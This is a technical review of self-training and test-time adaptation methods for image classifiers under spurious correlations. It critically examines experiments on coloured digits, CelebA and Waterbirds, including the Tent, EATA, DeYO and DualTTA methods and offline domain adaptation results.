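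Liu and colleagues' remedy has some extra protection because it uses two models. The student's confidence determines which images are selected, the teacher labels them, and generalized cross-entropy reduces the influence of labels on which the two disagree. This does not help if both models make the same confident mistake, which is likely if both rely on the background. *Trust Functions* (2026) warns that confidently wrong labels can destabilize a student under distribution shift, and proposes using the teacher's internal representations to judge labels instead.

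Unlabelled data is not enough to tell whether a group's accuracy is above or below 50%. In the Gaussian example, a group with 40% accuracy and a group with 60% accuracy have identical distributions of confidence once the signs are removed. Telling them apart requires some correctly labelled target images from the group.

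## Controlled experiments with coloured digits and faces

The first direct test of the theory appeared in the 2020 paper that proposed it, by Chen and colleagues. They trained small neural networks on images in which they had made colour correlate with the label, then ran entropy minimization on images where that correlation no longer held. Accuracy on the target rose in three of their four settings and fell in the fourth.

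### Tying colour to the label

The digits come from MNIST, which contains 70,000 grey images of handwritten numerals. Chen and colleagues used 20,000 images to train the source classifier, 10,000 to test it, 30,000 as unlabelled target data and 10,000 as target test images. To colour an image, they picked a number w between 0 and 1 and made two colour channels, one with the grey image multiplied by w and the other with it multiplied by 1 − w. The channels add up to the grey image, so a network can ignore colour by using the same first-layer weights for both.

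In the ten-class version, each digit has its own band of colours. The band for a 3, for instance, is w between 0.3 and 0.4. A source image gets a colour from its digit's band with probability p, and otherwise a random colour from the whole range. Target images always get a random colour from the whole range. Chen and colleagues tried p = 0.95 and p = 0.97. Since a random colour falls in the digit's own band a tenth of the time, the colour contradicts the digit in 4.5% of source images at p = 0.95 (about 900 training images) and 2.7% at p = 0.97 (about 540). Only these images penalize a network for relying on colour.

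The two-class version separates the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Here w follows a Gaussian distribution around 0.5 in the target, as the theorems assume for a spurious feature. In 90% of source images, w falls on the side of 0.5 that matches the label.

Both versions use a three-layer network with 128 and 64 hidden units. Chen and colleagues trained it on the source until it converged, then minimized entropy on the unlabelled target images alone, with a penalty on large weights.

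The face experiment uses the CelebA split described earlier, in which blond hair always indicates a man in the source but usually a woman in the target. Chen and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on the source, then minimized the entropy of its predictions on 57,000 unlabelled target photographs. During self-training, they also kept training the network on the labelled source images, which they did not do with the digit networks.

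| Experiment | Initial target accuracy | After self-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-class digits, p = 0.95 | 82% | 91% |
| Ten-class digits, p = 0.97 | 72% | 67% |
| Two-class digits | 94% | 96% |
| CelebA | 81% | 88% |

The classifier trained at p = 0.97 scored 98% on source test images, so a practitioner could not have predicted the failure from its source accuracy.

### Redrawing the colour of each digit

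For the two-class digits, Chen and colleagues tested separately whether the network relied less on colour after self-training, because a rise in accuracy doesn't show this. They recoloured each of the 10,000 target test digits 1,000 times and recorded the network's score for every colour. The mean of a digit's scores corresponds to μ, the signal part of the score in the linear model, and their standard deviation corresponds to the spurious spread σ. The theory predicts that self-training leaves the sign of the mean unchanged, moves the mean further from zero and reduces the standard deviation. All three happened for 9,251 of the 10,000 digits.

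Requiring all three makes the test reasonably demanding. A network can lower its entropy by multiplying every score by the same number, but that would increase both the mean and the standard deviation, so the digit would fail. The test is a little too strict, because a digit whose mean doubles while its standard deviation grows by a tenth also fails, even though it depends less on colour than before.

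The same mechanism produces both corrections and new errors. If a digit's scores across colours are roughly Gaussian, with a mean of 1 on the correct side of the boundary and a standard deviation of 0.8, the network mislabels it in about 11% of colours. If self-training moves the mean to 1.5 and the standard deviation to 0.4, that share drops to about 0.01%. When the mean is on the wrong side, the same change reduces the share of colours in which the digit is labelled correctly from about 11% to about 0.01%. In effect, the network labels each digit according to its mean score across colours, so self-training helps if more digits have their mean on the correct side than on the wrong side.

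| Label before and after self-training | Digits | Changed as the theory predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 349 | 271 (78%) |
| Right, then wrong | 86 | 45 (52%) |
| Right both times | 9,286 | 8,785 (95%) |
| Wrong both times | 279 | 150 (54%) |
| All | 10,000 | 9,251 (93%) |

The overall figure of 93% somewhat overstates the theory's accuracy, because most digits were classified correctly both before and after self-training. Of the 435 digits whose label changed, 316 (73%) changed as predicted. The theory explains most of the corrections, but something else produced more than a fifth of them and nearly half of the new errors. Presumably how the network represents shapes also changed, in ways that a linear model with fixed features can't capture.

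Two smaller checks agree with the theory. Chen and colleagues plotted the score of every test digit in a neutral colour (w = 0.5), and more scores were far from zero after self-training. They also repeated the two-class run with the simplified loss from the theorems, exp(−|s|), and it affected target accuracy in the same way as the true entropy.

The paper reports no recolouring test for the run that failed, where it would have been most informative. The drop in accuracy from 72% to 67% doesn't by itself show that the network came to rely more on colour, because the network could have become worse at recognising shapes instead.

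### How often to relabel

On the ten-class digits, Chen and colleagues also compared entropy minimization, which in effect relabels after every update, with less frequent relabelling. For the latter, they split 300 epochs into 3 rounds of 100, 6 of 50 or 30 of 10, and generated new pseudo-labels at the start of each round.

All three schedules raised target accuracy, but entropy minimization reached a higher accuracy in the same running time. Chen and colleagues suggest that practitioners may benefit from more rounds with fewer epochs each. The result fits the earlier argument that stored labels limit how much the student improves.

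This comparison measures speed under a fixed budget, so it doesn't show which schedule would be best with unlimited time. The paper also reports it only for a case where self-training helps. If the pseudo-labels are making the classifier worse, frequent relabelling might well speed up the damage, and a student that stays close to its teacher would then be safer. A comparison at p = 0.97 could have tested this.

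### How much the single failure shows

Chen and colleagues conclude from the run at p = 0.97 that self-training needs a reasonably accurate source classifier in practice. The run does show that self-training can lower accuracy on real image data when the target colour is independent of the label. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error is only about half a percentage point, so the choice of test images can't explain the five-point drop. The paper doesn't report how much the result varies between training runs.

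The experiment can't separate the effect of lower initial target accuracy from that of greater reliance on colour, because raising p causes both. The digit results also don't establish a general threshold between 72% and 82%, since even in the linear theory no single initial accuracy separates success from failure. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 81% for faces, because guessing gives 10% accuracy with ten digit classes and 50% with two face classes.

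Self-training also ran for 300 epochs at p = 0.95 but only 50 at p = 0.97, and the paper gives no reason. Chen and colleagues computed each gradient on the whole target training set, so an epoch is a single update and the failed run had only 50 updates. In the linear model of Garg and colleagues, with small steps, the balance between signal and spurious weight moves in one direction throughout, so a longer run would only have made things worse. A network with hidden layers need not behave that way, and with more updates its accuracy might have kept falling, levelled off or recovered.

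A conference reviewer of Chen and colleagues' paper called the experiments "ad-hoc" and objected that they don't show whether the data meet the theorems' assumptions. The colour in the two-class digits is Gaussian by construction. But the ten-class digits, where the failure occurred, have uniformly distributed colours and more classes than the theory covers.

Another reviewer asked why the face experiment needed the labelled source loss. This loss is meant to keep the network close to the source classifier so that it doesn't lose the signal features it has learned. But hair colour predicts gender perfectly in the source, so the loss never penalizes using hair colour and may even preserve its use. The rise from 81% to 88% is evidence for the two losses combined. Without a run that omits the source loss, we can't tell what entropy minimization would have done alone.

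### A second test on faces

Jain, Tsipras and Mądry (2021), in *Combining Diverse Feature Priors*, ran an experiment similar enough to serve as a partial replication. Their labelled data has 500 blond women and 500 non-blond men. Their unlabelled data has 1,000 people from each of the four combinations of gender and hair colour, so the two attributes are independent, as the theory requires.

The comparison used four networks that received different information from each photograph. A standard network processed the whole photograph. Two others received only outlines, produced by the Canny and Sobel edge detectors, which remove most of the colour. The fourth, a BagNet, processed the image only in small patches, so it had to rely on local texture and colour. In each of 20 rounds, each network labelled the unlabelled images and then trained on its most confident pseudo-labels together with the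 labelled data. The share of unlabelled images used for training rose by 5 percentage points per round until all were included.

Jain and colleagues also repeated most of the experiment with 4,000 unlabelled images in which hair colour still matched gender perfectly. This serves as a control, because any gain that also appears with these images can't come from images that contradict the correlation. The table shows accuracy on CelebA's standard test set.

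| Network | Labelled data only | After self-training, hair independent | After self-training, hair still matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.1% | 71.6% | 73.3% |
| BagNet | 69.4% | 64.9% | 69.2% |
| Canny outlines | 80.9% | 85.7% | 80.5% |
| Sobel outlines | 82.9% | 85.4% | – |

The Canny network gained about five points when hair colour was independent of gender and nothing when the two still matched, as the theory predicts for a good starting classifier. The BagNet lost more than four points on the independent data and almost nothing on the matched data, so the images that contradicted its rule seem to have made it worse. This looks like reinforcement, and the test is better controlled than the one that failed on digits, because only the make-up of the unlabelled data changed.

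The standard network's results are harder to interpret. Its score rose from 67.1% to 71.6% with independent data, but the network gained slightly more from matched data, which contains no contradicting examples. Much of the rise may therefore come simply from training on more faces. Jain and colleagues then trained a new standard network from scratch on the final pseudo-labels, and this one did better with independent data (71.9%) than with matched data (69.1%).

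Initial accuracy doesn't predict whether self-training helps in these cases either. The BagNet started about two points above the standard network, but it lost accuracy on the independent data while the standard network gained. The networks differ in other ways too, but the result fits the theoretical point that the effect of self-training depends on which features a classifier uses as well as on how accurate it is.

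Their second dataset shows what happens when the source classifier has learned almost nothing except a spurious colour. They took photographs of ten kinds of object and animal and tinted each labelled image with a colour specific to its class, leaving the unlabelled and test images untinted. Self-training raised the standard network's accuracy from 14.0% to 17.6% and the BagNet's from 13.1% to 13.5%, where guessing would give 10%. The outline networks started at about 55% and gained about one point. In the digit experiments the target colours varied at random, but here the target images have no tint, so a classifier that relies on colour gives self-training very little signal.

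### What average accuracy leaves out

Jain and colleagues also report accuracy by group, which Chen and colleagues do not. The new standard network trained on the final pseudo-labels has an average accuracy of 71.9%, which breaks down as follows.

| Group | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 2,480 | 97.8% |
| Non-blond men | 7,535 | 95.9% |
| Blond men | 180 | 55.6% |
| Non-blond women | 9,767 | 47.1% |

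After self-training on a pool that included 1,000 non-blond women, the network trained on the pseudo-labels still classified most non-blond women as men. The corresponding figure was 35.4% with the BagNet's pseudo-labels and 77.3% with the Canny network's. Jain and colleagues don't give the group accuracies before self-training, so these figures show how much reliance on hair colour remained, but not how much self-training had removed or added.

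About 12.4% of the photographs in the same test set show blond women, one of the two groups for which Chen and colleagues' source correlation is misleading. If their target has similar proportions, a network could mislabel nearly all of these women and still reach the 88% average accuracy of the earlier face experiment.

That extreme is unlikely. Chen and colleagues show a random sample of the faces that self-training corrected, mostly blond women, non-blond men and people with hats or unusual hairstyles. This is decent evidence that the corrections concern hair colour. But we can't tell from a sample of corrections how many errors remain in each group or which new ones appeared. We also can't tell whether the network has stopped using hair colour or has begun to use blond hair as evidence for a woman, since either change would raise average accuracy in this target.

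### Experiments that vary the correlation

Two values of p are too few to locate the switch between success and failure, or to show whether it is as abrupt as in the linear simulations. Several later experiments use finer steps, but they either vary something other than p or don't use self-training.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) has the closest source-side experiment. It trains a small convolutional network on digits in five classes and five colours, with several strengths of source correlation, and then refits only the last layer on labelled data without that correlation. For correlations below 0.95, worst-group accuracy nearly matches that of a network trained on data with no colour correlation. The earlier layers therefore still represent digit shape well, and the problem is mainly how the last layer weighs shape against colour.

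This suggests another possible explanation for the failure at p = 0.97. With so few contradicting images, the source network may not have learned the shapes well, in which case changing the balance between shape and colour would not be enough. Chen and colleagues similarly note that this classifier "does not learn the right features". The two digit datasets differ in their classes and colours, though, so the value of 0.95 doesn't carry over from one to the other.

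*Beyond Invariance* (2022) trains a classifier on images with one strong correlation between colour and class, then tests it on 21 targets that range from complete correlation in one direction to complete correlation in the other. Its method estimates from unlabelled images how common each combination of class and colour is, and adjusts the predictions to match. This improves performance on most targets, and with more unlabelled images the results approach those of a version given the true proportions. But the classifier never trains on its own predictions, so its mistakes can't build up as they can in self-training.

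*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) uses pseudo-labels on coloured digits and also varies the target correlation. Its pseudo-labels come from a predictor trained to rely on features that are stable across domains, and it uses them to learn how colour relates to the label in the new domain, so that colour can inform predictions there. Liu and colleagues vary the minority share in small steps but keep the teacher fixed. None of these four experiments strengthens the source correlation step by step and then trains each classifier on its own predictions. An experiment would need to do both to find where between 0.95 and 0.97 the result on the ten-class digits changes.

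## Test-time adaptation on Waterbirds and coloured digits

The digit networks in those experiments saw the same target images dozens or hundreds of times and could change all their weights. A deployed model can adapt much less, because it predicts a small batch of test images, takes one gradient step on that batch and moves on. With batches of 64, the whole Waterbirds test set gives about 90 steps, whereas the theorems allow as many steps as it takes to bring the spurious weight to zero.

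*Tent*, the entropy-minimization method, also limits each step to adjusting the scale and shift of the normalization layers. If one channel in such a layer responds to water and another to webbed feet, reducing the first channel's scale acts like reducing the background weight in the linear model. If a single channel responds to both, no choice of scale can separate the two features.

Several later methods change which images the model adapts to. EATA and SAR skip images whose predictions have high entropy, on the view that confident predictions are more often right. With two classes, EATA's usual threshold keeps only images predicted with more than about 92% confidence. MEMO adapts to each image separately. It makes many altered copies of the image, minimizes the entropy of the average prediction over them, and restores the original model before the next image.

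### Scores before and after adaptation

*Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2024) compares these methods on two benchmarks. The first is Waterbirds, with test backgrounds that are independent of the label. The second has two classes of digits, 0–4 and 5–9, coloured green or red. Each class has a usual colour, which a digit has in 80% of training images but only 10% of test images. The correlation between colour and label is therefore reversed in the test set, whereas in Chen and colleagues' digits the target colours were independent of the label.

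The table gives their results in percent. SENTRY checks whether a prediction stays the same when the image is slightly altered, and DeYO ("Destroy Your Object") is Lee and colleagues' own method.

| Method | Digits, average | Digits, worst group | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 63.4 | 20.1 | 83.2 | 64.9 |
| Tent | 57.1 | 9.8 | 83.0 | 54.1 |
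| MEMO | 63.8 | 6.2 | 82.3 | 50.5 |
| SENTRY | 63.2 | 15.8 | 85.8 | 60.9 |
| EATA | 60.8 | 18.0 | 82.4 | 52.4 |
| SAR | 58.4 | 12.4 | 82.6 | 53.4 |
| DeYO | 78.2 | 67.4 | 87.4 | 73.9 |

Every method except DeYO lowered worst-group accuracy on both benchmarks. On Waterbirds, Tent lowered worst-group accuracy by almost 11 points but average accuracy by only 0.2, so other groups must have gained. The same methods work well on photographs with noise, blur and similar corruptions, where Tent raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 18.0% to 43.1% and EATA raised it to 47.8%.

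MEMO's mistakes cannot build up from one image to the next, but its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds still fell by 14 points, so accumulated error is not the only way adaptation can do harm. Accuracy probably fell because the altered copies of each image distort the bird more than the colours of the scene, which makes the average prediction over the copies depend more on the background.

Tent also replaces the means and variances that the normalization layers stored during training with those of the current batch. This replacement may account for part of Tent's drop, but Lee and colleagues do not report results for a network that makes only this change.

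Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when they reran Tent, EATA and SAR for *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation*. All three methods lowered worst-group accuracy on both benchmarks. On Waterbirds, Tent raised average accuracy from 81.8% to 83.6% while worst-group accuracy fell from 62.9% to 55.0%. Lee and colleagues also cite an earlier benchmark study, *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023), as evidence that standard methods fail under such shifts. *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2023) compares 13 methods but uses corrupted images and natural shifts, so it does not bear on this question.

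### Which conditions the benchmarks break

The theorem of Chen and colleagues allows the spurious feature to be present in the target domain, as long as it is independent of the label. The Waterbirds test set meets that condition, and the starting accuracy is not especially low, at 83% on average and 65% in the worst group. Lee and colleagues consider the theorem impractical, partly because the spurious feature "does not exist in the target domain", but that is not quite the theorem's assumption.

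Waterbirds violates the limit on the spurious spread, which requires that labels rarely depend on the background. If the network confidently calls a duck on a lawn a landbird, the background must far outweigh the duck in the score, and such confident errors are common in the worst group. The backgrounds also form two clusters, whereas the theorem assumes a single Gaussian peak.

The coloured digits break several conditions at once. The colour is not independent of the label, and the worst group's accuracy starts at 20%, far below chance. Overall accuracy probably starts below chance as well. Nguyen and colleagues average accuracy across the four groups, and the scores of Lee and colleagues fit the same definition. If MEMO's 6.2% accuracy is for one of the two large groups, its average over images could not exceed about 58%, yet the table gives 63.8%. An average over groups gives half the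 weight to the two groups with the usual colour, which make up only a tenth of the test images. If the unadapted network labels 90% to 100% of those digits correctly, its accuracy over all test images is only 34% to 42%. Even the most permissive result described so far, for a margin at least as large as the spurious standard deviation, requires initial accuracy above chance.

Reversal alone need not make self-training fail. Suppose shape and colour each take the values +1 and −1 in the linear model with the loss exp(−|s|). The table shows how the weights change per unit of step size, first when shape outweighs colour and then when colour outweighs shape.

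| Starting weights (shape, colour) | Target | Change in shape weight | Change in colour weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.5 | Independent | +0.42 | −0.19 |
| 1.0, 0.5 | Reversed | +0.57 | −0.52 |
| 0.5, 1.0 | Independent | −0.19 | +0.42 |
| 0.5, 1.0 | Reversed | −0.52 | +0.57 |

Reversal makes the colour weight fall almost three times as fast when shape decides the pseudo-labels, because colour and shape disagree in more images. If colour decides the pseudo-labels, those images reduce the shape weight instead. The benchmark combines reversal with a network that relies heavily on colour, so the two causes cannot be separated from its scores, but the calculation suggests that the starting classifier is the cause.

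Tent's results on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, show the effect of low starting accuracy without a planted spurious feature. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* includes scores for 15 kinds of image corruption on a 100-class task. Tent lowered accuracy for the three corruptions where CLIP started below 15%, in one case from 14.2% to 3.7%, and raised it for the other twelve, where CLIP started at 16% or higher. Only the corruption varied between these tests.

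### When the most confident predictions are the worst

On Waterbirds, EATA and SAR did slightly worse than Tent in the worst group, even though they filter by entropy to guard against bad pseudo-labels. When Lee and colleagues divided that group's images into quarters by entropy, the most confident quarter had the lowest accuracy. Heat maps of extremely confident predictions may explain this, since the network attended mainly to the bird when it was right and more to the background when it was wrong.

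They also measured how well entropy ranks the images in this group. The measure averages the error rates for the most trusted 1% of images, the most trusted 2%, and so on up to 100%. The group's error rate is about 35%, so a random order would score about 35% and a perfect one about 7%. Entropy scored 56.3%, much worse than random.

This fits the long tail of confident mistakes that Jones and colleagues found on the same dataset. Because of that tail, the filter selects the group's worst labels even though the group starts well above 50% accuracy.

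### Harmful examples

Lee and colleagues give a formal account of how one confident image can make a classifier worse. They call an example *harmful* if training on it narrows the gap between the two classes' average scores. For a linear classifier, their Proposition 1 gives an exact condition. Let D₁ be the difference between the two classes' average values of the shape feature on the test data, and D₂ the same difference for colour. An image with features x₁ and x₂ and pseudo-label y is harmful if

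y · (x₁·D₁ + x₂·D₂) < 0

Entropy minimization on an image x adds a positive multiple of y·x to the weights, which changes the score of any other image x′ by the same multiple of y·(x·x′). Averaging this change within each class and subtracting one average from the other gives the expression above.

Suppose a model gives shape a weight of 2.5 and colour a weight of 2. For digits of the positive class, the shape feature x₁ is 1 if the digit is clear and 0.2 if it is faint, and the colour feature x₂ is +1 for the class's usual colour and −1 for the other. Nearly all the digits in the test set are clear, so D₁ is about 2. D₂ is 0 if colour is independent of the label, and −1.6 if only 10% of digits have the usual colour.

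| Digit | Colour | Confidence | Pseudo-label | Value, independent target | Value, reversed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Usual | 99% | Right | +2.0 | +0.4 |
| Faint | Usual | 92% | Right | +0.4 | −1.2 |
| Clear | Unusual | 62% | Right | +2.0 | +3.6 |
| Faint | Unusual | 82% | Wrong | −0.4 | −2.0 |

In the reversed target, training on the faint digit in its usual colour is harmful even though its label is right and the classifier is confident. The most useful image is the clear digit in the unusual colour, which the classifier is least sure about. EATA's threshold would keep the first two rows and drop the other two, so EATA would train only on digits whose colour agrees with the pseudo-label. Without a filter, the faint, mislabelled digit changes the weights most, because the gradient of the true entropy peaks at about 82% confidence.

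The definition of harm does not capture an increase in the colour weight when colour is independent of the label, because that weight then has no effect on the gap between the class averages. In the independent target, the condition therefore classes the faint digit in its usual colour as helpful, even though a step on that image raises the colour weight five times as much as the shape weight and so increases the spurious spread. On Waterbirds, Proposition 1 explains the harm from mislabelled birds but not the harm from correctly labelled birds that make the model rely more on the background.

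### Destroying the object

DeYO adds a second test to the entropy filter. It cuts the image into a 4×4 grid, shuffles the patches and runs the network again. Shuffling breaks up the bird's outline but leaves the local colours and textures of the scene. DeYO uses the image only if the probability of the original pseudo-label drops sharply, which means the prediction depended on shape. Among the images it keeps, it gives more weight to those with a large drop and low entropy.

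For the two benchmarks, Lee and colleagues required the pseudo-label's probability to drop by more than 0.5 after shuffling. A probability cannot exceed 1, so an image passes only if its shuffled version gets the opposite label. Suppose that shuffling removes only the signal part of a linear score. Then every image that passes has a background that favours the opposite label, so a gradient step on it must lower the background weight and increase the classifier's use of shape. This holds whatever the relation between background and label in the target, even if the background starts with the larger weight. As the background weight nears zero, the prediction for a shuffled image approaches fifty-fifty and no more images pass, so the weight stops near zero.

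An ablation on Waterbirds shows how much each filter contributes. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. (The paper heads the column as an average, but the values match its worst-group scores.)

| Images used | All images count equally | Images weighted by entropy and shape |
|---|---|---|
| All | 55.3 | 60.0 |
| Low entropy only | 54.9 | 57.6 |
| Shape-dependent only | 66.6 | 76.0 |
| Both conditions | 62.6 | 73.1 |

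The shape test accounts for most of the improvement, and adding the entropy filter to it lowers accuracy by three to four points. All these versions adapt the same layers, so the choice of images affects accuracy regardless of the effect of the new batch statistics. The shape test has to be strict, though. When Lee and colleagues kept every image whose probability dropped at all, worst-group accuracy was 58.8%, below that of the unadapted network.

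Applying the shape test to source training as well, for the last 150 of 200 epochs, raised worst-group accuracy after adaptation from 74.2% to 77.7% with DeYO and from 52.9% to 58.7% with Tent.

### The assumption about shape

DeYO uses no group labels, but its results depend on a built-in assumption that shape is the signal feature, which cannot be inferred from the unlabelled data. When Lee and colleagues replaced shuffling with mild alterations that preserve the object, worst-group accuracy fell to 60.8% on Waterbirds and 4.2% on the digits. In the ranking test described above, such alterations scored 35.6%, no better than a random order, while patch shuffling scored 14.8%. Covering the centre of the image scored 13.8%, because that is where the birds appear in Waterbirds.

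Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the test can discard good examples when a correct prediction relies on local detail, because that detail survives shuffling. Nguyen and colleagues raise the same objection for datasets of drawings, product photographs and other visual styles. On one of these, Office-Home, DeYO left accuracy at 59.1%, the same as no adaptation, while Tent reached 61.1%. The test could also favour the wrong images if the spurious feature were an object with a distinctive outline.

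The mix of backgrounds in the target data also matters. Suppose shape indicates the right class for 95% of images and always outweighs the background. The images that pass are those where shape and background disagree, and how reliable their labels are depends on how often images have the usual background for their class.

| Target | Images on their usual background | Share that pass | Correct labels among these |
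|---|---|---|---|
| Still correlated | 95% | 9.5% | 50% |
| Independent | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| Reversed | 10% | 86% | 99.4% |

When background and label are still correlated in the target, unusual backgrounds are rare, so a disagreement is as likely to come from a misread shape as from an unusual background. Both of Lee and colleagues' benchmarks fall in the rows that favour the method. The real filter is also much less precise than this idealized one. On the coloured digits, Nguyen and colleagues found that DeYO used 18.8% of the images, and about 77% of those had correct labels.

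Lee and colleagues also adjusted other settings to suit the benchmark. They used thresholds of 0.2 or 0.3 elsewhere, turned off the entropy filter for the digits and multiplied the learning rate by five on Waterbirds, where DeYO skips many images. Someone who deploys a model without knowing the type of shift would have less information for choosing these settings.

### Raising entropy on suspect images

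Nguyen and colleagues' method, DualTTA, also uses images that DeYO would skip. It applies one alteration that shuffles the image's patches and another that keeps the layout but randomly changes the mean and spread of each channel in an early layer, which roughly corresponds to changing the image's colours and contrast. If a prediction changes under shuffling but not much under the change of style, DualTTA treats it as likely correct and lowers its entropy. If shuffling makes little difference but the change of style lowers the probability by more than 0.7, DualTTA treats the prediction as likely wrong and raises its entropy.

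Raising the entropy reverses the gradient. In the example above, the step now lowers the colour weight, so the faint, mislabelled digit changes from the most harmful image to a helpful one. The algorithm does not need the correct label because it only moves the score towards zero.

The table gives Nguyen and colleagues' results in percent.

| Method | Digits, average | Digits, worst group | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group |
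|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 63.5 | 20.1 | 81.8 | 62.9 |
| Tent | 56.5 | 9.0 | 83.6 | 55.0 |
| SAR | 58.1 | 11.8 | 82.9 | 53.6 |
| EATA | 60.7 | 17.6 | 80.7 | 52.2 |
| DeYO | 78.0 | 65.6 | 87.2 | 72.0 |
| DualTTA | 82.1 | 68.8 | 88.4 | 72.5 |

On the digits, DualTTA improved on DeYO by 4.1 points on average and 3.2 in the worst group. The paper's text gives the average gain as 4.54 points, which does not match its table. In the Waterbirds worst group, DualTTA led DeYO by 0.55 points, or three or four of 642 images. Lee and colleagues' own results for DeYO on that group range from 73.1% to 74.2%, so the difference is too small to rank the two methods.

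The second alteration may explain the uneven gains. Changing the channel statistics changes the digits' colour, which is the spurious feature, but it cannot change a Waterbirds background from forest to lake. Ablations on the digits show that raising entropy accounts for the smaller part of the improvement. Without that step, average accuracy was 80.7%, still well above DeYO, while dropping the shuffling test lowered average accuracy to 74.6%. Adding the entropy-raising step to DeYO and EATA increased their averages by 1.2 and 1.7 points.

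### Several adapted copies

*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* observes that many different classifiers can reach the same low entropy. It reports five runs of DeYO on blurred photographs, with one image per batch and only the random seed changed. The final entropies lay between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy reached only 34.6%, so an operator could not have picked the best run by its entropy.

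The proposed remedy is to adapt three copies of the normalization parameters and average their predictions, which takes about three times as much computation. An extra term in the loss keeps the copies different. One version of this term pushes their parameters apart, and another pushes their predictions apart. The version that worked best penalizes copies whose losses respond in the same way to changes in the input, which should discourage them from all relying on the same feature. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five seeds.

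| Method | Coloured digits | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | 56.3 | 81.9 |
| SAR | 57.3 | 83.2 |
| DeYO | 76.9 | 86.5 |
| Three copies, no extra term | 79.2 | 87.9 |
| Parameters pushed apart | 80.4 | 88.3 |
| Predictions pushed apart | 80.2 | 88.5 |
| Different responses to the input | 81.3 | 89.2 |

Averaging three copies, without any term that keeps them apart, accounts for about half of the improvement over DeYO. The method also selects images with DeYO's shuffling test, so it too assumes that shape is the signal feature. The paper does not report worst-group accuracy or the unadapted network's scores on these two datasets. The method's best version is 2.7 points above DeYO on Waterbirds, but the higher average does not establish that the worst group improved. Nguyen and colleagues found that Tent raised average accuracy on Waterbirds by 1.8 points while worst-group accuracy fell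 by almost 8.

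## Offline adaptation on larger benchmarks

In offline adaptation, unlike test-time adaptation, the algorithm has the whole unlabelled target set in advance and can keep training on the labelled source data, so restricted training is a less likely cause of failure and the make-up of the target set matters more.

### A target that contains only waterbirds

In *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested offline methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and coloured digits. For each dataset, they merged three groups into the source and used the remaining one as the target. The Waterbirds target is waterbirds on land, with 56 unlabelled images for adaptation and 642 for testing. The CelebA target is blond men (1,387 unlabelled images) and the digit target is green zeros (2,998). The table gives target accuracy in percent.

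| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only training | 48.4 | 35.5 | 0.9 |
| ATDOC | 47.3 | 31.8 | 3.1 |
| STAR | 49.8 | 24.4 | 2.2 |
| Proposed method | 87.3 | 85.0 | 7.5 |
| Proposed method, tuned without target labels | 83.3 | 76.0 | 4.9 |

Kim and colleagues describe ATDOC and STAR as pseudo-labelling methods. ATDOC, from *Domain Adaptation with Auxiliary Target Domain-Oriented Classifier* (2020), stores information about all the target images in a memory and uses it to build a second classifier, which supplies the pseudo-labels. Kim and colleagues cite a different paper for ATDOC, on clustering, so their version may differ. Their appendix describes STAR as averaging the predictions of several stochastic classifiers, which makes it a less direct test of pseudo-labelling.

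Neither method clearly beat source-only training on Waterbirds, and both did worse than it on CelebA. Kim and colleagues blame spurious correlations, which lead to wrong pseudo-labels. But each target in their design contains only one class, which adds another difficulty. Every Waterbirds target image shows a waterbird, so a classifier that always answered "waterbird" would score 100%.

The background is also land in every target image, so the target has no ducks on water for comparison. In the earlier example of clear and half-hidden ducks, suppose that the shape weight is 1, the background weight is 0.5, and every duck is on land. The classifier's pseudo-labels are then correct for the clear ducks and "landbird" for the hidden ones. Per unit of step size, each clear duck lowers the background weight by 0.368, and each hidden duck raises it by 0.819. Allowing for the change in the shape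 weight, reliance on the background falls only if clear ducks make up more than about 59% of the target. The source-trained network labelled only 48% of the real target images correctly. If the wrong labels have the larger effect, the classifier can end up labelling every image "landbird", which has the same low entropy as labelling every image "waterbird".

Methods that match the overall distribution of features in the two domains have a related problem. Only 22% of the source images show waterbirds. If the two distributions matched perfectly, a classifier that was accurate on the source would label about 22% of the target images "waterbird", although all of them show waterbirds. DANN, a method of this type, reduced accuracy from 48.4% to 35.8%.

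A shortage of target images doesn't fully explain the poor results, since CelebA supplied well over a thousand. Kim and colleagues also tested the methods on shifts between three sets of ordinary digits, where the target contained all ten classes and no deliberately added spurious feature. With 100 unlabelled images per class, ATDOC raised accuracy by 24 to 32 percentage points. With 10 per class, ATDOC helped on two of the three shifts and STAR helped on all three. Initial accuracy was also lower on these shifts, at about 60%, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the spurious feature, the missing class and the initial accuracy.

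### What the 87% could mean

The proposed method also trains on pseudo-labels. It first trains a network on all the source data and freezes its features. It then fits ten simple classifiers to random subsamples, each a fifth the size of the source data. Finally, it trains a new classifier on the target images, using a weighted average of the ten classifiers' predictions as soft labels. At each step, it gives more weight to the source classifiers whose predictions the new one matches worst, and slightly alters the image features in the direction that increases the loss.

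Kim and colleagues justify the subsamples by assuming that the target contains the same groups as the source in different proportions. This assumption doesn't hold here, because the source has no waterbirds on land. The subsamples vary in their number of landbirds on water, the only source images in which the background doesn't match the bird. But each subsample contains about 37 such images, with a standard deviation of 6, so the ten classifiers probably don't differ much.

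The gain from 48% to 87% is large, and tuning without target labels gives a slightly smaller one, but neither establishes that the classifier relies less on the background. Every target image has a land background, so lowering the background weight changes their scores in the same way as making the classifier more likely to answer "waterbird" for any image. If the scores are Gaussian with equal spread in each group, moving the decision threshold by 1.2 standard deviations would produce the whole gain. It would also reduce accuracy on landbirds on land from, say, 99.5% to 92%. Kim and colleagues report accuracy only on the target group, so their results can't rule out such a threshold shift.

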